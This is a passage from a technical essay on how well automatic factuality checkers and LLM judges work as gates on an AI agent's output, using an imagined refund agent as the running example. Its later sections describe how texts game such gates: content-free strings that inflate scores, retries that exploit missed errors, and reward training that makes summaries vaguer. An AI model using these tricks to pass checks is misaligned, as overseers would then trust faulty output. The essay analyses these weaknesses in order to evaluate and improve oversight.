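To catch 95% of faulty refund decisions, a gate as good as the NLI model in *TRUE* would also stop about 580 of every 900 sound ones, and a gate as good as the ensemble would stop about 490. A metric would need an AUC of about 0.98 to catch 95% of the faulty decisions while stopping only 10% of the sound ones.

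### Newer checkers and LLM judges

Checkers have improved since 2022, but not enough to change that picture. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks specialised checkers and LLM judges (large language models prompted to assess a text) on how well they judge whether documents support given statements. The benchmark began with the MiniCheck project, whose best model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% in 2024. In November 2026, *GauntletScore* reported 79.5%, which its title describes as matching the best published checkers. The benchmark gained a dataset in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Both are below the 85% of the imaginary refund gate, which caught 80% of faulty decisions and passed 90% of sound ones.

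GauntletScore's results also vary widely around the average, from 60.0% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, to 90.6% on REVEAL, which Jacovi and colleagues built from reasoning chains. The system scored 9.3 points higher than one of its two readers did alone on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, but 3.9 points lower on claims from Wikipedia.

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of checker on six of the same datasets. MiniCheck had an average macro-F1 of 81.4% and AlignScore 80.5%. Among the LLM judges, GPT-5 reached 85.9% and GPT-4o 78.0%. The best judges were four or five points ahead of the small checkers. The judges tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be further ahead.

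These figures are hard to reconcile with GauntletScore's. On ExpertQA, Bai and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 72.9% for MiniCheck, but a checker with a balanced accuracy of 60% cannot have a macro-F1 above about 67%. Either MiniCheck is much better than GauntletScore on that dataset, or the two teams prepared the data differently. A checker's published score is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

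Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, tested seven LLM judges on 2,625 facts from 120 summaries of conversations. Three graduate students labelled each fact as supported or not, and their majority vote set the final label. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 74.9% for a Qwen model to 87.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

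DeepSeek, the best judge in the study, had a balanced accuracy of 87.1%, but it probably missed more than a fifth of the unsupported facts, which is a high rate for a gate. When it judged the full benchmark of 50,400 summaries, it passed about 95% of the facts. If it passed the same share in the test, it must have passed at least 95% of the supported facts. Given its balanced accuracy, it must then have caught between 74% and 79% of the unsupported ones.

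In the same study, Zhou and colleagues used three of the judges, with balanced accuracies from 80.5% to 87.1%, to rank 28 language models by how well, on average, the source supported their summaries. The rankings agreed closely. The judges can therefore help someone choose a summariser, even though each makes many mistakes about individual facts.

### Results by type of error

A single figure also averages over kinds of error, and some are much harder to catch than others. Bai and colleagues had language models plant errors of known types in sound texts, and people checked 519 samples. The table gives the share that each system labelled correctly without a worked example in the prompt. For a faulty text, the system had to name the type of error, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean it missed the fault.

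| What is wrong | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 | InFi-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action or relation | 80% | 80% | 64% | 94% |
| Wrong person or thing | 76% | 62% | 57% | 92% |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 45% | 59% | 62% | 88% |
| Wrong reference between sentences | 50% | 44% | 42% | 100% |
| Reversed order or cause | 3% | 0% | 17% | 89% |
| Information from outside the source | 84% | 82% | 61% | 97% |
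| Nothing | 85% | 80% | 41% | 88% |

The last row measures false alarms on sound texts. GPT-5 found fault with 59% of these texts. This conflicts with its lead on the six other datasets and suggests that an LLM judge's strictness depends heavily on the prompt and the texts.

The general-purpose models did worst on reversed links between events, where every event is right and only the relation is wrong. GPT-4o identified one of 30. The refund agent's mistake was similar.

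The team trained InFi-Checker, its own small model, on errors planted in the same way as those in the test. Its balanced accuracy was 92% on that test, but fell to 82% when a different language model planted the errors. On FRANK, which contains errors that summarisation systems really made, it scored 77.2%, and the best general-purpose model scored 77.1%. Its lead on planted errors therefore mostly comes from training on errors planted by the same method.

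Blind spots of this kind make the normal-curve illustration too optimistic. Suppose a metric scores 80% of faulty texts below every sound text, but scores the other 20% no differently from sound texts. Its AUC is 0.90, and the normal curves would predict that a gate catching 95% of faulty texts also stops 43% of sound ones. The actual figure is 75%, because the gate must catch three-quarters of the faulty texts that score like sound ones, and the threshold that does so also stops three-quarters of the sound texts.

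### A correlation of −0.95

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement. The researchers took 100 questions with reference answers and wrote five versions of each answer. The first is a faithful paraphrase, and each later version alters more facts, until about 80% are wrong. In an answer about American independence, the second version moves the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August, and by the fifth the colonies are escaping Spanish rule.

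The team then scored all 500 answers and compared the scores with the level of damage. The experiments date from 2025 and used GPT-4o-mini and small open models.

| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges (six models) | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS, which checks atomic claims with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Atomic claims checked by an NLI model | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |

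The Pearson correlations use scores for individual answers, not averages, so they avoid the problem with comparing systems. But they compare the scores with the amount of damage the team intended, and no person rated the 500 answers.

Kendall's tau measures whether items come out in the right order. In a blog post also called *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gatti Pinheiro, a member of the team, describes it as a check on "relative order". The team doesn't specify in either account which answers it ranked against each other. If it had ranked all 500 together, the 100 answers tied at each level would normally keep the usual form of tau from going much beyond −0.89. A value of −0.95 therefore probably comes from ranking the five versions of each answer and averaging over the questions. A gate can't make that comparison, because it has only one answer to a question and must compare that answer's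 score with a fixed threshold.

The Pearson correlation is more relevant, but much of it comes from the easy contrast between intact and badly damaged answers. A gate has to separate the paraphrase from the first damaged version. If scores fall by the same amount at each level and are normally distributed with equal spread within each level, a correlation of −0.87 over five levels corresponds to an AUC of about 0.81 between neighbouring levels, which is close to what the NLI model achieved in *TRUE*. Under the same assumptions, the best LLM judges' correlation of −0.74 corresponds to an AUC of 0.71.

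LLM judges look less reliable when their individual decisions are counted directly. Gharsallah and colleagues cite FBI, a 2024 benchmark of 2,400 deliberately corrupted answers, on which the judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average. The inserted errors included faulty reasoning and failures to follow instructions as well as false facts.

### Mistakes in the human labels

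Some of a metric's apparent errors are mistakes in the test's human labels. *TRUE* rechecked 80 texts that all three leading metrics had got wrong and found that 35 were mislabelled. It also found mislabelling in 27 of 100 texts that only one or two of the metrics had got wrong, and in 10 of 100 texts chosen at random.

Even the 10% rate in the random sample has a large effect on measured AUC. If one label in ten is wrong, and the errors fall at random on two classes of equal size, then

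measured AUC = 0.1 + 0.8 × true AUC

A perfect metric would score an AUC of only 0.90, and the ensemble's measured 0.86 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.95. In the illustration above, the false alarm rate would then fall from 55% to 25% when the gate catches 95% of errors. The metrics may therefore be considerably better than their published scores. However, label errors may not be random. If the same phrasing misleads both annotators and metrics, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the measured AUC will be too high.

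*TRUE* also cites 2021 research by Freitag and colleagues in which metrics were sometimes "better" than non-expert annotators. That finding and the 35 mistaken labels are good reasons not to treat quick annotations as the truth. They don't show that metrics can replace careful readers, because careful readers had to decide which labels were wrong. Those readers also upheld the other 45 labels, so three differently built metrics all made the same mistake in those cases.

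Even expert annotators disagree. Those in Zhou and colleagues' study had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They could consult language models on hard cases, provided they asked at least three, so some of the labels aren't independent of the kind of system being tested. The DeepSeek judge found support for only 82% of the facts in summaries written by people, compared with 93% for summaries by the weakest small model in the study. The judge's scores don't show whether people write looser summaries than models do or the judge rejects inferences that people consider fair.

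Label errors make it hard to certify even an excellent gate. Suppose annotators mark 100 texts as faulty, but 10 of them are sound. A perfect gate will pass those 10 and appear to miss 10% of errors. To show that a gate misses fewer than 1% of errors, a team needs labels with an error rate below 1%, which the consistency datasets in *TRUE* don't provide.

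## Do the metrics stay accurate on new subjects and longer texts?

An error rate measured on one set of texts may not hold for another, and the results in *TRUE* varied widely even between datasets of similar kinds. Suppose the shop with the refund agent starts selling medical devices, which involve words and facts absent from the metric's training data. The shop also replaces its one-paragraph policy with a thirty-page contract, far longer than the passages the metric was trained to compare with a claim. Finally, it moves the agent to a newer language model, which makes different mistakes from the older models whose errors the metric was trained to detect.

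### New subjects

*Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (Huang, Chan and Ji, 2023) gives early evidence that automatic metrics can become less accurate on a new subject. The paper presents a system that corrects false claims using a given piece of evidence. Three graduate students judged the output of this system and its rivals on 100 claims from Wikipedia and 40 from biomedicine, and the team compared these judgements with automatic scores. For FactCC, an entailment metric, the Kendall correlation with human ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.225 on Wikipedia claims to −0.076 on biomedical ones. For QAFactEval, it fell from 0.379 to 0.272. The correlations for SARI, a much older metric that mostly counts shared words, were 0.383 and 0.412, but SARI needs a correct answer to compare with, which a safety gate doesn't have.

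Huang and colleagues blame the lack of biomedical training data. In one of their examples, the evidence describes what the protein clathrin does during mitosis (cell division). The entailment model scored a sentence about anaphase, only one stage of mitosis, higher than the correct sentence about mitosis as a whole.

Recent medical results are mixed. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.304 between NLI scores and human ratings of factual consistency for 51 summaries of clinical trials, and the scores were least informative about unsupported claims. *ReEvalMed* (2025) tested whether metrics can distinguish clinically significant errors in medical reports from harmless ones, and AlignScore had the lowest overall score. A wrong drug dose and a reworded heading can both reduce agreement with a source, and AlignScore's general training data includes nothing that would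 help it distinguish the dangerous error from the harmless change.

The evidence check in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) did much better, matching clinicians' judgments on 19 of 20 facts from hospital discharge summaries. Clinicians upheld all ten facts that the check had passed. With so few facts, the 95% interval for the share upheld runs from 72% to 100%, so more than a quarter of the facts it passes could be unsupported.

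On legal documents, *HalluGraph* (2025) reports an AUC of about 0.89 for a checker that compares the names and relations in an answer with those in a lease or court opinion. The documents averaged only 450 words, and many of the errors were swapped names, which such a checker should detect easily. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces a harder test that uses claims from recent New York appeal decisions and variants written to mislead a checker.

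There is less evidence on code and on languages other than English. A survey, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), states that metrics that work on summaries often fail on code, but gives no error rates. *MEMERAG* (2025) provides human labels in several languages. It predicts that checkers tuned on English will do worse in other languages, but does not test this.

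*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on three sets of questions. Four small language models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, answered 50 questions from each set, and a program marked each answer by comparing it with reference answers. The NLI check had an AUC of 0.62 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, its AUC was 0.41, which is worse than chance.

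Both figures are unreliable. Only 14 of the 200 TruthfulQA answers were right, so sampling error alone could put the true AUC anywhere between about 0.48 and 0.76. The labels also record whether an answer was true, not whether a text supported it. About three-quarters of the NLI scores lay between 0.9 and 1, for right and wrong answers alike. Cherif attributes this to NLI models finding entailment in any fluent text, but under the paper's formula a score near 1 means the model found almost no entailment. It seems more likely that the NLI model often had no passage that could support the answer.

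Over all 600 answers, the NLI check reached 0.58. The best method, in which each model rated its own answer, reached 0.69. An LLM judge reached 0.51, but only after Cherif reversed its scores, which had run in the wrong direction.

### Longer sources and other forms

A metric can also fail on a familiar subject if the text takes a new form. Huang and colleagues found that QAFactEval extracted an average of 1.95 answers from a single-sentence claim, compared with more than ten from a typical summary. With so few answers to base questions on, one bad question can determine the score.

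In *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models*, Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024) compared AlignScore with human labels on several sets of dialogue summaries. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.52 on most sets but only 0.11 on FacEval, a set of 750 summaries. Testing AlignScore only on the other sets would not have revealed this weakness. G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4 to give a rating, reached 0.54 on FacEval, so the labels there can't be just noise. Zhu and colleagues do not establish the cause of AlignScore's low correlation.

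Text length is easier to study because researchers can vary it while keeping the metric fixed. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran one NLI model on answers, dialogue replies and summaries. ChatGPT had planted errors in about half of them. The model's AUC was 0.795 on answers, 0.713 on dialogue and 0.567 on summaries. At the threshold they had tuned for summaries, the model missed 29% of the faulty summaries and rejected about 60% of the sound ones.

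Much of that failure came from cutting the source to 800 characters, when the median source was 3,458 characters long. The next table shows results for other ways of feeding in the source.

| What the NLI model read | AUC on summaries |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| All of it, in chunks, using the lowest sentence score | 0.633 |
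| All of it, in chunks, averaging the sentence scores | 0.683 |

The AUC fell again at 3,200 characters because the typical input then exceeded the 512 tokens the model was configured for. The model's judgements got worse without raising an error. Chunking recovered the most AUC but took about twenty times as much computation, and the AUC was still lower on summaries than on dialogue.

Chunking also reduces accuracy, since a claim may draw on two distant parts of a document. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested a checker that can read long documents whole by giving it the documents in 500-token chunks. Among claims whose wording came from more than one chunk, more than 10% changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change stayed below 5%. In a gate, chunking would therefore mainly add false alarms.

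Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) ran the broadest test of length in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*. They used 711 human-written summaries. The source texts were science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and sets of computer science papers, with average lengths between 6,131 and 14,652 tokens. They had GPT-4o rewrite each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its meaning, then scored every version with six metrics. For most metrics, a program first retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, and their neighbours. The table gives the average scores on the legal summaries, where the metrics were least stable.

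| Version | BARTScore | SummaC | SummaC-Conv | AlignScore | MiniCheck | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Synonyms | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrased | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Simplified | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shortened | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Plainer vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
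| Source sentence added | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Negations added | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

(BARTScore measures how probable a language model finds the summary given the source. UniEval puts yes-or-no questions about the summary to a trained model.)

Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.38, enough to move a typical legal summary from above a 0.5 threshold to below it. MiniCheck and UniEval scores barely changed after most edits.

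The last row should be read differently because GPT-4o's negations often changed the meaning. For example, "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" became "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics". Mujahid and colleagues compared the rewrites with the originals using an NLI model, which labeled between 54% and 68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradictions, compared with about 5% at most for any other edit. They argue that some of these sentences may still be correct in context. But if many of them are false, a good metric should score the negated versions much lower, as MiniCheck and UniEval did, and the worrying scores are those that barely changed. AlignScore went from 0.21 to 0.20 on the negated science summaries and rose from 0.18 to 0.20 on the fiction.

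The scores also depended on how much text was retrieved. When each retrieved sentence came with two neighbours on either side instead of none, AlignScore's average on legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60. SummaC's rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, probably because its NLI model compares short passages. Changing the retrieval settings can therefore have the same effect on a gate as changing its threshold.

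To study scattered evidence, the team measured how similar each summary sentence was to the whole source. High similarity suggests a general statement that condenses many passages. On legal and fiction summaries, metric scores fell as similarity increased, most sharply for AlignScore and BARTScore. On science summaries, several metrics' scores rose instead, perhaps because different papers repeated the same point. An agent summarizing a long case file would write many such general statements.

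No person labelled the summaries as sound or faulty, so the low scores may partly reflect real errors. Because the edits were meant to be harmless, the test mostly measures false alarms. It doesn't measure how many errors the metrics miss in long documents.

### A different model behind the text

*FaithBench* (2024) collected summaries by ten language models that were recent at the time and had people mark the errors. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark deliberately uses summaries on which detectors disagreed, so the figure applies to hard cases rather than ordinary output. As models get better at writing, fewer of their summaries are easy to check.

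A checker can also be biased towards some models. Godbole and Jia found that on one set of news summaries, GPT-4-turbo overstated the room for improvement by 7.3 percentage points for small models but only 0.8 points for larger ones. InFi-Checker's ten-point drop when a different model planted the errors is a similar effect. The subject and length stayed the same in both cases. A shop that upgrades its agent would therefore need to test its gate again, even if the new agent makes fewer mistakes.

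### Why a threshold can fail while the ranking holds

Suppose the shop tunes its gate on eight refund notes and then uses it on eight warranty notes. The longer warranty terms lower every score by 0.25 but leave the order unchanged. (The scores are invented.)

| | Refund notes | Warranty notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 |
| Faulty | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 |

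Every sound note scores higher than every faulty one in both columns, so the AUC is 1 for each. A threshold of 0.6 separates the sound and faulty refund notes without error, but it rejects two of the four sound warranty notes. A threshold of 0.35 works without error on the warranty notes, but using it on the refund notes is more dangerous because it accepts three of the four faulty ones.

Real scores differ between subjects by similar amounts. In the stress test, AlignScore gave the original human-written summaries an average of 0.52 in law, 0.21 in science and 0.18 in fiction. MiniCheck's averages for the same subjects were 0.84, 0.32 and 0.56. A single threshold would treat the three subjects very differently, even if each metric ranked summaries well within each subject.

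Godbole and Jia measured the errors of five checkers at a fixed threshold of 0.5 on 14 datasets with human labels. For each of the two best checkers, the share of supported claims it passed and the share of unsupported claims it caught differed by more than 20 percentage points on half the datasets. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo missed 47% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 32% of supported ones. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy on that dataset, but the two error rates were nearly swapped.

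The best threshold also depends on how often answers are false. Cherif tuned thresholds on each set of questions to maximise F1 for false answers, then tested them on the other sets. The share of false answers was 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on a set of school science questions. Averaged over the six methods, thresholds from either of the first two sets gave an F1 of 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.85 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.06 on the school questions.

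Calling every answer false would score an F1 of 0.85 on Natural Questions and 0.96 on TruthfulQA, which matches or beats the metrics, so their high scores aren't evidence of successful transfer. The comparison reflects the questions more than the quality of the metrics, though it does show that a good F1 on one subject is little guarantee of a good F1 on the next.

### What the remedies recover

The easiest remedy is to label a few examples from the new setting and choose a new threshold. The clearest figures come from detectors other than entailment metrics, but the mechanism is the same. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) used a model that answers yes-or-no questions to detect alignment failures in AI systems. Over 31 benchmarks, fitting the threshold on ten labelled items raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793, while the best possible threshold would have given 0.849. Even a threshold fitted on half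 of each benchmark's items failed on 10 of the 31, in some cases doing no better than flagging every item.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a detector that uses a video model's internal state to judge whether the model has seen enough to answer a question. Where the proportion of positive cases had changed, refitting the threshold on eight labels closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap between the old threshold and the best one. Where the proportion had not changed, the old threshold was already almost as accurate as the best one, and refitting made accuracy worse. A team should therefore check whether its threshold has failed before replacing it.

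With so few labels, it's hard to estimate how many errors the gate misses. If two of ten labelled items are faulty and the gate catches both, its true missed-error rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. Godbole and Jia found that tuning thresholds on labelled claims reliably improved a checker's estimate of how often a system makes errors, but that estimate can be right even when many individual decisions are wrong. A new threshold also can't fix a metric that ranks items badly, as AlignScore does on FacEval.

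Training on the new subject can repair the ranking itself. Huang and colleagues further trained the question-answering and entailment models in their correction system on two biomedical question sets. Human ratings of how well the corrections agreed with the evidence rose from 0.413 to 0.628 on the biomedical claims, and from 0.797 to 0.835 on the Wikipedia claims. Those ratings describe the whole system, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the entailment model. *Auto-GDA* (2024) replaces scarce examples from the new subject with synthetic ones, and reports that this kind of training improves even MiniCheck, which already learned from synthetic data. However, InFi-Checker's drop suggests that a checker can learn the quirks of whatever model generated its examples.

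Larger checkers avoid some failures. G-Eval stayed accurate on FacEval, while AlignScore did not, and a model that can read a whole contract doesn't need to split it into chunks. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six language models as detectors on real conversations. The larger ones generally did better, but the paper concluded that they were still too unreliable to use without further training. Using a larger model also doesn't solve the problem of where to set the threshold. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo missed more unsupported claims than the much smaller MiniCheck model.

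## Can a text raise its score without becoming more accurate?

A metric's input can change by accident, as when the subject is new or the source is longer, but it can also change because something rewards high scores. For example, a developer may train an agent on the metric, or let the agent write several versions and keep one that passes. These practices make a gate safer only to the extent that higher-scoring texts are more accurate.

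### Reliance on surface features

*Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2021) altered six sets of sentences in four ways each and ran six metrics on the resulting 24 tests. The entailment metric FactCC had judged 86% of the original sentences in one set correctly. When a program made the sentences in that set false by replacing words with their opposites, FactCC identified only 13% of them as false. A version trained on half of FactCC's data plus 34,912 altered examples identified 80%. However, the same rules produced the training and test alterations, so the gain may not extend to other errors.

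A false sentence can therefore keep a good score if it still looks like the source. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) examined how much metrics depend on this resemblance. It tested QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and an LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini prompted to rate consistency).

They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as shared word pairs, shared names and the proportion of new words. They then ran it on other summaries and classed each one as easy if the network was confidently right, hard if it was confidently wrong, and medium otherwise. Every metric had a lower AUC on the hard summaries than on the easy ones. The AUC fell sharply for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, and fell less for UniEval, MiniCheck and the LLM judge.

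The drop suggests that the metrics partly rely on the same features as the network, but mislabelled summaries may account for some of it. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the network judges 80% of summaries correctly, whether or not their labels are correct. Among 1,000 summaries, it would disagree with 180 correct labels and 80 wrong ones. Nearly a third of its apparent errors would then be labelling mistakes, and a good metric would disagree with those labels too.

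### Corrections, rewordings and empty sentences

A more direct test is to change a summary and see how its score changes. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and then minimally corrected. They also had GPT-4 reword the uncorrected summaries in ways meant to keep the facts the same. A good metric would score the corrected version higher than the original and the reworded version about the same.

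Only the LLM judge consistently raised its scores after corrections and kept them stable when a rewording preserved the meaning. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. For most of the other metrics, adding an irrelevant but accurate source sentence to a faulty summary raised the score about as much as correcting the fault, or more. MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered the score when a rewording added negations but kept the meaning. Some of these score changes may be justified, since GPT-4 could have introduced errors and the researchers only spot-checked its work. Mujahid and colleagues later adapted these rewordings for their stress test on long documents.

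The added sentence changes the score partly through averaging, as the true sentences did when they padded the refund agent's note. An average may still suit someone comparing summarisers, since a larger share of the padded text is true.

Added text can raise a score without stating a fact. Ramprasad and Wallace tested two fixed strings that convey nothing about the subject of any document. On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, the strings alone scored on average more than 0.2 points higher than the summaries they replaced. Adding them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. The gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and summaries by much smaller ones.

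The paper also gives some individual examples, which the researchers picked to show large effects.

| Metric | Claim alone | Empty string alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

At a threshold of 0.5, three of the four claims would go from failing to passing, and the fourth would fall just short. The combined scores for UniEval and MiniCheck match the average of the two parts. A gate that required every sentence to pass separately would still stop those two claims. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the average would be about 0.63, so something besides averaging raised the score.

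The LLM judge's scores barely changed, but some judges are less resistant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers used to train language models. In one of those studies, judges compared responses, some of them nearly empty, with a reference answer. On average, Llama-3-70B passed 81% of the bad responses and Qwen2.5-72B passed 67%, while GPT-4o passed 15% and OpenAI's o1 passed 6%.

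### When the source contradicts the judge

An LLM judge's knowledge from training can interfere with checking a text against a source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with claims from Wikipedia, each paired with a false variant and a rewritten article that supports the variant. The judge should favor the summary supported by whichever article it receives. With genuine articles, it gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 0.2% of cases. With rewritten articles, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world, it did so in about 3% of cases.

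Three percent is still low, but it covers only the cases in which the order reversed. The average gap between supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed, so a gate with a fixed threshold could make more mistakes than the reversal rate suggests.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in a related task. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, which was either a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, or a plausible mistake. The table gives the judges' accuracy on science questions, where the effects were generally largest.

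| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Half of the candidates matched the reference, so GPT-4o did no better than chance with random replacements. The judges did especially badly on candidates that matched the replacement reference, which they often rejected. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer to the question. The judges could therefore do the task, but they relied on what they had learned when it conflicted with the reference.

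Larger models were not reliably better, and more detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step prompting did not solve the problem. However, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The plausible replacements are also closer to the cases a shop would encounter. For example, if the shop used to allow refunds within 14 days and a judge had learned that rule, the judge might reject a correct statement of the new one.

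GPT-5's result doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem in general. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer questions using only a given passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its prior knowledge in an implausible way than when the two agreed. This drop isn't an error rate for a gate, because GPT-5.2 was answering questions rather than judging answers, and some of the passages were absurd. The models in the study also tended to rely more on a passage when it was repeated.

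### Selecting for the metric's mistakes

Agents might never write the strings in Ramprasad and Wallace's test. Ramprasad and Wallace defend the test by arguing that researchers present these metrics as suitable for any pair of document and summary, so it is unclear which inputs would count as out of bounds. That doesn't establish how often such text occurs, and it may be very rare if nothing rewards an agent for its score.

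The objection also applies to some of the highest figures for judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched each judge's own outputs for words it would wrongly accept. When these words were added, judges accepted more than 90% of bad responses in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With more realistic additions, the rate was 28% to 58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

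A selection process can also find a metric's mistakes without anyone looking for them. Suppose the refund agent writes a new version whenever the gate stops one, as some agent designs allow. The gate described earlier passes 90% of sound decisions and 20% of faulty ones. If each version had an independent 10% chance of being faulty, 2.4% of the decisions that passed would still be faulty, the same as without retrying.

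An agent that misunderstands the policy is different, because it gets the same requests wrong every time. If the gate misses a faulty version with probability m, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k faulty versions passes is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

With m = 0.2, the chance is 20% for one version, 49% for three and 67% for five. If the agent always fails on 100 of 1,000 requests and gets the rest right, up to five attempts per request would pass nearly all 900 sound decisions and 67 faulty ones, so about 7% of the passed decisions would be faulty.

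Real errors are not independent across attempts. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of the tests that decide whether a program fixes a software bug. An automated attacker got a known-wrong fix past the tests on 18.4% of tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, two would have been enough to reach 33%. Evidently, the tests for some tasks keep catching wrong fixes, while others have gaps that a second or third attempt can get through.

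Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions also raises the score more than the quality. Suppose a score is the sum of a text's quality and a random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 versions will score about 2.5 above average, but only half of that gain is better quality, and the other half is error.

### Training on an entailment score

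Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times and adjusts the model so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used it to train a summariser on the entailment score from the large NLI model that led the results in *TRUE*. The reward was

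reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailment) − α × drift

Here drift is how far the summariser's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. The penalty helps keep the model from losing its ability to summarise while it is trained to score highly. Roit and colleagues tried two values of α and varied the randomness of the writing. They also trained a model in the ordinary way on only the examples that the NLI model accepted.

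| Training | NLI model accepts | People find it supported | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 27% | 21.7 |
| Ordinary, on filtered examples | 75% | 31% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83% | 39% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 95% | 57% | 17.7 |

The human ratings cover 100 summaries, with three raters each, and have a margin of error of about five points. Even so, the entailment reward with the lighter penalty clearly made the summaries more accurate. Raters also said that 78% of the summaries covered the important information, up from 62%. This is good evidence that optimising for a metric can improve a text.

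It is also a warning about using the same metric as a gate after training. The NLI model would have rejected only about 5% of the final summaries, while people found 43% unsupported, so at least 88% of the unsupported summaries would have passed. For the ordinary summariser, the minimum is 50%. These minimums are approximate because the NLI figures cover the whole test set and the human figures only a sample. Training removed many of the errors the metric could detect, so it missed most of those that remained.

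Roit and colleagues looked at 39 summaries that most raters had found unsupported. In 28 of them, the fault was a small added detail, usually one such as a name, number or job title that wasn't in the article. The NLI model had accepted most of these. One summary correctly called a man an ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The researchers suspect that the NLI model relied on its own knowledge in such cases, as LLM judges can.

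The summariser also raised its score partly by including less information. Of 60 changes that reversed the NLI model's verdict, 27 dropped a detail and 13 replaced one with something vaguer. The smallest summariser, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries to about half the length of the human-written ones. A refund agent under the same pressure might omit dates from its notes, giving a supervisor less to check.

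### What separates improvement from collapse

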